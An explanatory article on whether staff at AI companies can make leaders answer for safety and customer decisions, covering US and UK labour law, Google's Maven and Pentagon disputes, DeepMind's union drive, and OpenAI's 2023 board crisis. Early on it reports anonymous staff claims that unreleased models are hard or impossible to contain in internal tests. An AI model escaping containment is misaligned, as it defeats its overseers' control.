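# Whether employees can demand answers from the leadership of AI companies

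## What it means for employees to demand answers

Employees of AI companies have repeatedly asked their leaders to account for safety decisions, public promises and the choice of customers. The best-known disputes range from staff petitions at Google over military work in 2018 to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. Most involve frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. Staff have raised their questions at all-hands meetings (company-wide meetings where leaders speak and usually take questions), in petitions, through internal complaint channels and sometimes in the press.

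In the United States, executives have no general duty to answer employees' questions. The duties that do exist come from company policies, which the company can rewrite, and from a small number of laws.

### What staff know and outsiders do not

A frontier developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, decides what the results mean and chooses how much to publish. The people who ran the tests know which failed and which nobody finished. Staff also hear about security lapses and notice when a team never receives the resources the company publicly promised it. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on how AI companies handle dissent, the public and regulators could probably learn only from insiders whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards. Some dangers could also appear long before a release, while only the company's staff are using the model.

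*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said staff were arguing over whether to release such models, or even train new ones. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

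Mills's sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many of the sources' colleagues agree with them. Nor can they check the companies' replies, because the models, test results and records of the delay are inside the companies.

The same difficulty applies to promises. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, to pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. A shareholder reading the quarterly accounts could not tell whether the company had kept that promise for a particular model, but an engineer whose team asked for two more weeks of testing and got three days would have a fairly good idea.

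Insiders can be wrong. An engineer who sees only one team's results may think a decision is reckless when it rests on evidence that another team holds. Executives also have reasons to stay silent. Transformer acknowledges that they rightly fear making their companies unmanageable, or giving staff licence to release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. These concerns affect how a company should answer, and to whom, more than whether it should.

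### Asking, objecting, reporting and disclosing

In a hypothetical case, a company announces that it fully tested a new model's ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing it. A researcher on the testing team remembers that a third of the test runs crashed, and that her team tested a version a week older than the one now on sale. She may be missing something, since another team could have rerun the tests. She can respond in four ways, all of which people tend to call "speaking up".

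| Act | What she says | Who receives it | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | "Did anyone test the version we released?" | Her manager, the head of testing, or the chief executive at an all-hands meeting | Nobody, unless company policy or custom requires it |
| Objecting to a decision | "We should withdraw the claim until we finish the tests." | Whoever made the decision | Nobody; the decision-maker can hear her out and carry on |
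| Reporting a breach | "Our safety policy requires complete tests, and we did not complete them." | A compliance officer, a designated channel or the board | It depends on the rule: a policy may promise an investigation, and some laws require a response |
| Disclosing outside the company | The same facts, perhaps with documents | A regulator, a legislator or a journalist | The company owes her no reply; a regulator may extract one but need not share it with her |

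Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The term best fits the last two acts. Raising a concern is broader and means telling the company, through a manager or a formal channel, that something seems wrong, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

A question may have an innocent answer and accuses nobody, but it also gives the researcher the weakest claim to a reply. She can object without doubting the executives' honesty, because she may accept every fact they state and still think they chose badly. A manager who wants to avoid dealing with a report of a breach can treat it as an objection ("we weigh the risk differently") and close the matter without looking at the test logs. Conversely, an employee who merely dislikes a decision may report it as a breach if that is the only way to get an answer.

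Many worries about AI safety do not involve a broken rule. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. This definition does not require anyone to have broken a rule. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that legal frameworks that protect people who disclose violations of existing law might not easily protect someone who fears a catastrophe that no law covers.

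The journalist who wrote the Transformer article has worked extensively with whistleblowers. He reports that they generally raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the press or legislators. His experience suggests that many leaks begin as unanswered questions, but it does not show how often internal channels work, because a reporter only meets the people for whom they failed.

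### The default position of a US employee

Most employees in the United States work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. Transformer describes most OpenAI staff as at-will employees who could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them, so they could lose much more than their salaries.

Employees also owe the company confidentiality. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. Trade secrets are details of how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. Confidential information is any nonpublic fact about the company, including internal discussions and safety systems that give it no competitive advantage. The crashed test runs in the invented case are confidential information rather than trade secrets because no rival could build anything from them,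 but the researcher still may not mention them to a friend. In June 2024, current and former staff of AI companies objected to this breadth in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote, in a passage that Quartz reproduced, that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

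The law bars employers from retaliating against employees, by dismissal, demotion or other harm, for certain disclosures, known as protected disclosures. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that some statutes give employees only a right to sue after retaliation, while others add a financial reward. An employee who wins may get her job back, with damages. US rules that protect people who report financial irregularities might cover AI staff who can frame their concerns as financial irregularities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public-sector employees, although private companies build most of the large models. California and the European Union have laws that go further for AI staff. In a letter that Transparency International U.S. (2025) published, a coalition of whistleblower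 groups opposed any federal measure to override state AI laws, partly because it would endanger such protections.

These rules mostly limit what an employer may do to someone after she has spoken. They do not give her a general right to an explanation of company strategy. If the researcher asks at an all-hands meeting whether anyone tested the released version, the chief executive can decline to answer.

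### To whom executives answer

A chief executive answers to the board of directors, which can dismiss him. Shareholders normally elect the board, and a company listed on a stock exchange must publish accounts and not mislead investors. Regulators can demand documents where a law gives them the power. Employees, as employees, have no role in this system of accountability.

Anthropic's governance is unusual. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation (The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026)). Its directors can therefore weigh stockholders' financial interests alongside a stated public mission and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But this doesn't make the directors accountable to those people, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term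 Benefit Trust* acknowledges. The company therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors. Since the stock market listing of November 2026, the trust has elected four of the seven directors, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a separate share, and public shareholders cannot outvote either (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). An Anthropic employee who wants to compel an answer from Amodei would have to persuade a director or a trustee to ask on her behalf.

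Directors get much of what they know about a model from the executives whose claims they are supposed to examine. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a unit that would give the board independent information. The paper proposes that the unit also serve as a contact for whistleblowers, because misconduct is hard to see from outside and insiders often keep quiet out of loyalty or fear. By that reasoning, a board has its own interest in hearing the researcher's question about the crashed tests.

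### Exit and voice

Employees without a right to an answer still have some power, because they can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it or stop buying from it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He assumed that people can generally exit without losing anything unless loyalty holds them back, whereas voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. His formal theory dealt with consumers, and Freeman and Medoff applied it to the workplace in 1984, according to *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*.

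Management can easily ignore a complaint from an employee who will stay whatever happens. It has more reason to answer if she might leave and her departure would stall a project, give a competitor a scarce specialist and make her colleagues wonder what she knew. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin attributes part of the success of past pressure on AI companies to their fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", and that hiring and keeping people will become harder. Wiblin wants more such pressure, so he is not a neutral judge of how well it works, but the mechanism is plausible in a business that competes so hard for researchers.

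A threat to leave only helps if leadership believes it, and leaving can be very expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts already public. Refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned (AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*). *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later political science reply to Hirschman, holds that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, and that the problem arises when leaving is possible but difficult. If that carries over to companies, AI staff are in a weak position, because they can resign but may lose a fortune by doing so. A stock market listing makes leaving easier, because employees can sell their shares, but it also gives everyone who stays a reason to care about the share price.

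An employee who resigns also loses the inside access that made them worth listening to. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate hearing that he had resigned from OpenAI because he lost faith that AI companies would, by themselves, make responsible decisions about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He could then speak to senators, but he could no longer see the next round of tests from inside the company.

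### Four questions to put to each case

The cases range from a union drive to a board's removal of a chief executive, and four questions make them comparable.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a hypothetical engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model, while the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. A policy that lets the engineer ask only the research lead is no use to her, because the lead made the decision she doubts. A good policy names someone outside the chain of command whom employees may ask, accepts worries about danger as well as reports of lawbreaking, and lets people write anonymously.

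At best, a named person must answer an employee's actual question within a fixed number of days, and the employee knows where to go if the deadline passes. Thanking her for her courage and promising to take safety seriously would not count, nor would answering an easier question at an all-hands meeting. A company may have to withhold some details, such as those of an unrepaired security flaw, but it can say that it is withholding them and let a director see them.

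Employees need to be able to check the answers they get. Suppose the head of testing tells the researcher that another team reran the crashed tests. She can quickly find out whether this is true if she, or someone who does not report to the head of testing, can open the logs. Some companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access, who could do this kind of checking. If she only gets a reworded version of the public claim, she learns nothing new. The internal channel should be open to checking too. Karl Koch, founder of a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, told Transformer that he wanted companies to publish figures on how often staff use their internal channels and how each report ended.

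In a good outcome, an employee who demands answers keeps her job, access and prospects, and has a right she can enforce if she loses any of them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concludes that government programmes would work better with legal protection, anonymity, financial rewards, adequate staff and advice for people still deciding whether to report. The cases include only people who came forward, not those whom fear kept silent. Most AI employees who want an answer from their own chief executive are also in a different position from these whistleblowers, because they are not yet reporting anything to a government.

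Dismissal is the most obvious bad outcome, and often the hardest to judge. The three people OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Similar disputes are likely because an employee needs documents to show that a public claim is false, and almost any document that would show this is confidential.

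## Google and DeepMind: staff questions, petitions and a union over military work

For about twenty years, Google employees could regularly question the company's leaders. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin started a weekly all-hands meeting in 1999 for staff to voice concerns and talk openly, according to *Google will no longer hold weekly all-hands meetings amid growing workplace tensions* (2019). Employees called it TGIF, for "Thank God It's Friday", even after Google moved it to Thursday afternoons so that offices around the world could join. Typically, someone presented a new product or feature and then executives took questions (9to5Google, 2019).

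### Questions that staff could vote on

Staff asked their questions through an internal tool called Dory, which Fortune (2017) describes as a system for asking and voting on questions. According to Narayan (2024), in *Is AI helping Google leadership dodge difficult Qs posed by staff?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would himself answer those with the most votes. An executive can easily ignore one engineer's question, but if two thousand colleagues have voted for it, they will notice when he skips it. Still, only custom obliged Pichai to answer, and staff could check his answers only against what they already knew.

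Employees who asked questions also risked being named online. In August 2017, Pichai dismissed the author of a memo on diversity, then cancelled a town hall about the memo after someone leaked the Dory questions. He told staff that websites were naming employees who had asked them.

Leaks were also his reason for cutting back TGIF. In November 2019 he made the meeting monthly and limited it to product and business strategy, with separate town halls for workplace issues. In an email to staff, which NDTV reported from the Washington Post, he complained of a "coordinated effort" to share the conversations outside the company after every meeting. Staff could arguably still ask about a military customer under the new agenda, but they had about a quarter as many chances to do so.

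By August 2024 Google had replaced Dory with Ask, an AI tool that summarises what staff submit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings*, reported that employees said this gave leaders an easy way out. A summary can combine ten versions of the same question, but it can also turn a question with a checkable answer, such as "did we sign this contract in March?", into a request for thoughts on government work.

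### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video and could help target drone strikes. Google's staff first raised it at a companywide meeting, where Diane Greene, then head of the cloud business, defended Google's part in it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Many employees did not accept her answer and turned to a petition.

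Their letter, which Software Ethics Casebook reproduces, asked Pichai to cancel the project and asked Google to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The signatories anticipated the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, and wrote that this did not make the project "any less risky for Google" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

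More than 3,100 people had signed the letter by 4 April 2018, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018), and nearly 4,000 had by May. A Google spokesman objected that most had signed before the company could explain the project, which it called "non-offensive". About a dozen employees then resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, and one of the employees complained about how leadership was treating people's concerns. More than a thousand AI researchers signed a separate letter in support.

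The campaign worked, at least in part. Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven* describes the company's change of course, and Google left the project in 2019. In 2018 it also published its AI Principles, a list of what it would and would not do with the technology. They ruled out using Google's AI in weapons mainly meant to injure people or directly help injure them, and in surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

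The staff had asked for a broader ban on warfare technology, which would have covered logistics software for an army at war and perhaps Maven itself. The principle covered only weapons meant mainly to injure, so Google could keep selling cloud services to armed forces without breaking it, and it did. They had also asked for enforcement, but the principles gave employees no way to challenge a contract that seemed to break them.

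### A letter, sit-ins and the end of the pledge

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has said the acquisition agreement barred military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, reports both Hassabis's statement and the pledge in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

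On 16 May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. According to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*, they did not name a military but linked to a report about Google's contract with Israel's armed forces. They also wanted a review of how military clients were using DeepMind's technology, and a new governance body. According to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*, Google had still taken no decisive action when the letter became public that August, and a signatory was openly dissatisfied with its response.

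The review would have been very useful to anyone who doubted the company's assurances. Google had said that Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to Israel, was not meant for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, but staff had no way to check whether this was true in practice.

In the United States, employees protested against Nimbus more forcefully that year by holding sit-ins, and Google dismissed some of the protesters. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London who worked on electricity grids, first learned of Nimbus from news of the dismissals and later helped to organise colleagues there.

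Google dropped its weapons and surveillance commitments on 4 February 2025, when Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing revised principles. He later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed. He describes no consultation with staff before leadership made the decision. The current principles include human oversight and alignment with international law and human rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. An employee would find it much harder to show a breach of those than a breach of "we will not build weapons".

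### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for all lawful uses. Turner expected Google to agree, so he wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and sent it to Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior people reviewed it first, and Turner says the senior staff never got back to him.

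Turner also had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, hoping to persuade him to threaten to resign. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and his departure would have hurt Google. Turner thinks the contract would contain some binding limits if Dean had made the threat, so he guesses that Dean never did. Only Dean and his superiors know whether that is right. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind on the same day. Alphabet, Google's parent, did not explain what had prompted the changes, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*.

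Other employees wrote another open letter, one of several that circulated among AI companies' staff that year, asking Google to reject all classified work. About 600 people signed, and more than 20 directors and vice presidents did so openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google still signed a deal with the Pentagon in April. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and says the company never announced it internally. Fortune (2026) reported that a memo did tell staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to.

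The two sides disagree about how much the contract restrains the Pentagon. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, it allows "any lawful government purpose" but restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto uses and little visibility into them. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and principles. If Kirsch is right about Google's limited visibility, its executives could not fully answer questions about how the military uses Gemini.

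Liguori also resigned in October. She told the BBC that people feared for their careers and felt watched. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Both accounts could be true, since employees may not trust the channels that exist.

### The London union drive

DeepMind's London staff had by then begun to seek a more formal position. The organising started in February 2025, the month the weapons pledge went. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, jointly with a second union, Unite. They wanted:

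- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the old commitment on weapons and surveillance restored
- an independent ethics body
- an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds

Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that DeepMind staff were also considering "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve products such as Gemini.

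The 98% counts only people who had already joined the CWU. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* carried a statement from a DeepMind spokesperson, who pointed out that there had been no vote to unionise. On 19 May management refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

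The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition, to find that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had sent human resources to conduct "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who did not. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's report on the filing, puts the number of staff involved at roughly 1,000, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the vote was still coming "soon", but gave no date.

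Organisers have reason not to assume they will win. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) describes a ballot at another technology employer that pays well, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, which closed on 26 November with a turnout of 93.2%. Rockstar's staff have different grievances, so the result is little evidence of opinion at DeepMind, but it shows how much the views of committed union members can differ from those of the wider workforce.

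The recent Employment Rights Act makes it easier for unions to reach that workforce by giving them a right of access to workplaces. In November, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 UK employees. The agreement excludes DeepMind, but UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees* says a separate arrangement for DeepMind is likely.

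### What collective labour law adds

In Britain an employer that recognises a union must negotiate with it. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, the employer must also give the union, on request, information without which its negotiators would be seriously hampered. If the employer refuses, the union can complain to the Central Arbitration Committee. Google's TGIF meetings never gave staff a right to answers or an outside body to complain to.

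The duty covers only subjects the union has the right to bargain over. When the committee imposes recognition, those are pay, hours and holidays unless the parties agree on more. DeepMind's lawyers reportedly argue that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. A union could therefore be entitled to salary data but not to information about the Pentagon contract. The Act also exempts information the employer received in confidence, so a classified agreement would probably be exempt on that ground too.

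An employer can agree to a wider scope. At Rockstar, recognition would have brought consultation on the introduction of AI and on layoffs. The DeepMind unions could ask for something similar on military work, but Google would need a reason to agree. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) suggests that a union could be a public-relations problem for Google and could even lead it to slow its British investment, which would hurt the staff too.

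Staff can also seek information and consultation without a union, under the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004. At a company with at least 50 employees, they can request a formal arrangement for informing and consulting them if enough of them sign. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, default rules require the employer to tell elected representatives about the recent and probable development of its activities. The employer must also consult them on decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised, at a meeting with the relevant level of management, and give a reasoned response to their opinions.

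That is about as close as British law comes to a general duty to answer staff. A large military programme that moved DeepMind researchers onto new work might require consultation, but a sale of existing Gemini models probably would not, because nobody's job would change much. The employer can withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the business, and it can still go ahead after hearing the representatives.

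US law does more to protect employees who act together than to make employers answer them. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars private employers from punishing employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. This clearly covers a petition about pay or dangerous working conditions. A petition to drop a customer is less surely protected, because the protection weakens as the subject moves away from the signatories' own interests as employees. The demand for a right to refuse projects has a stronger claim to protection, since it concerns what an employee must do at work.

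Legal protection also depends on the form of a protest. Since 1939 the Supreme Court has allowed employers to dismiss strikers who seize a building. A brief, peaceful stoppage on the premises can remain protected, but whatever questions the protesters are asking, a sit-in gives the employer grounds for dismissal that a petition does not.

The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people with real authority to hire, discipline or direct others, and the courts have excluded managers who make policy. The directors and vice presidents among the 600 people who signed the 2026 letter probably had the most influence on Pichai, but those who work in the United States would probably have the least protection.

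### What the petitions won

The Maven campaign ended Google's part in one contract and produced a public commitment that lasted until 2025. The letters of 2024 and 2026 achieved nothing comparable, and Turner says the Pentagon deal contains no binding concession to employees who raised ethical concerns.

Current and former employees told Fortune that by 2026 staff had less leverage than they had during Maven. One person Fortune quoted said it was harder to organise because Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google's rivals had also signed similar agreements, so engineers who objected had fewer other companies to move to. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the Maven total, and Google had decided to defend the work openly.

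Google issued the 2018 principles as a statement about itself, not as an agreement with the employees whose protest led to them, so it could change or withdraw them without anyone's consent and without breaking a contract. Because the principles were public, the reversal was visible, which caused the company some embarrassment and helped to start a union. But the prospect of embarrassment deters only leaders who would rather lose the business than be embarrassed.

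Employees' promises to the company were firmer. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's researchers signed employment contracts that forbid them to disparage the company for life, and that it is looking to amend the clause after Liguori's campaign. Turner concludes from his own failure that ethical commitments need binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve.

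A union agreement would not automatically bind Google, because British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless it says in writing that it is. But any terms that become part of individual employment contracts do bind the employer. If the London staff won a contractual right to refuse military projects this way, Google could not remove it by editing a web page, and an engineer punished for using it could sue for breach of contract.

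## OpenAI, November 2023: staff demand an explanation from the board

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff confronted the board of directors, whereas Google's petitioners had been arguing with executives. The board had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and would not explain why in any detail. Within five days nearly the whole staff had threatened to leave, Altman was back in his job and three of the four directors who removed him had left the board. The explanation came out later in pieces, some of it only in court in 2026.

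### A board that did not work for investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money from investors, with a cap on their returns and the nonprofit's board in control. According to OpenAI, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time. Those directors could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. All investors and employees signed paperwork that began with a large notice putting the mission ahead of profit.

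The nonprofit's articles of incorporation define that mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", not as seeking private gain for anyone. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said in NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort* that leadership repeatedly told staff that its primary fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in someone else's interest) was to humanity. Employees therefore had reason to expect that the board might one day do something bad for the business. But they couldn't vote for directors, and the directors had no obligation to explain themselves to staff.

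On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three were independent and held no shares: the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning.

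### From one sentence to 747 signatures

In its statement that Friday, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for Altman's departure, that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. It did not say when he had not been candid, or about what. Altman heard the news on a video call a few minutes before the statement came out, and Microsoft, a major investor, heard it about a minute before. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

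At an all-hands meeting, Sutskever defended the decision to fire Altman and denied that it was a hostile takeover. An internal memo said the reason was not "malfeasance", but staff still did not know what the reason was.

The executives pressed the board for more over the weekend. Staff described these requests in their letter of 20 November, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes at length. They wrote that the executives had asked many times for the facts behind the allegation and never received written evidence, and they accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith. According to the letter, the executives suggested that the directors resign in favour of a "qualified board", and the directors replied that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". If a director did say this, it was a defensible reading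 of the structure, since a board that exists to serve a mission can let a company fail, but it was a very poor way to win over the staff.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, who promised an investigation into the dismissal. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning. During those days Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad". Jurors read the exchange in 2026, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

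Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman on Monday, and the letter went to the board the same day. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* counted more than 500 signatures from a staff of roughly 770. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) cites people with direct knowledge who put the total at 747 by the end of the day. The Associated Press had a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever signed the letter while still a director and posted that day, "I never intended to harm OpenAI" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

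The letter's signatories demanded that the directors leave and Altman be reinstated; they were no longer asking for evidence. The board refused at first and was prepared to test whether people would really quit, but on 21 November it agreed to take him back. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

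### Why the letter had force

Microsoft had made it easy for OpenAI's staff to leave, which Hirschman calls "exit", by assuring them that it had jobs for all of them, at matching salaries and under the same boss. The board controlled the company's contracts and computers, but it could not build anything with them if the researchers left. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the staff letter, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman returned, "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

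Signatories of the letter said only that they "may choose to resign", so it is impossible to know how many would have left. Microsoft was also mediating, and venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI were exploring legal action to force the board to reverse its decision. The letter, the mediation or the prospect of legal action might each have been enough on its own.

Staff also had a financial interest in the outcome, which complicates the idea that they were holding the board to account. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal at risk. A matching salary at Microsoft would not by itself have replaced a stake at that price, so employees with shares did best if the threat to leave worked and nobody had to carry it out. This does not prove that they signed for the money, and many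 of them plainly admired Altman. But OpenAI's 2019 structure kept directors with such an interest from voting on this kind of conflict.

Some employees may have signed because nearly everyone else had. By Monday night only 23 names were missing, and anyone who did not sign had to consider that Altman might return. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him, though she was not a neutral observer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, was one of the few who did not sign. Zvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner agreed the directors should have resigned but objected to details of the letter, in particular that it did not ask for the new board to be independent.

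The signatories also knew far less than the directors. They had one sentence from the statement, whatever Sutskever had said at the meeting, and their own experience of Altman, which for most of them was good. Sutskever had the evidence, much of which he had gathered himself, and he still signed, which suggests that a person could believe the board's charge and sign anyway to stop the company from falling apart.

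### What staff and the public learned later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that Taylor and Summers had chosen it after interviewing several firms. Both had become directors through the settlement that brought Altman back. Over three months the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 the company published a summary of a few paragraphs but not the report itself, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). A New Yorker investigation in 2026 found that many employees and executives had expected a written report.

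The summary that OpenAI released criticises the old board for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman an opportunity to respond to its concerns. It says the directors did not expect to destabilise the company. It attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concludes that the directors acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

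The summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the board. It states that the board's public statement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, which means only that the directors believed what they wrote. Conduct can be dishonest without making removal compulsory. The staff had asked for the facts behind one allegation but received a judgement on the outcome from the review. The board then expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

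Toner gave examples in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had given the board screenshots and documents showing him lying and manipulating people. Her account does not strictly contradict WilmerHale's finding on safety, because directors can stop trusting what a chief executive tells them about safety checks without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. But an employee who read only the summary would have concluded that the dispute had nothing to do with safety.

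More came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, filed in 2024 against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. RTÉ reported that Sutskever told the court he had spent about a year gathering evidence for directors of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. The New Yorker had already described a dossier of about 70 pages that he and others compiled at the board's request.

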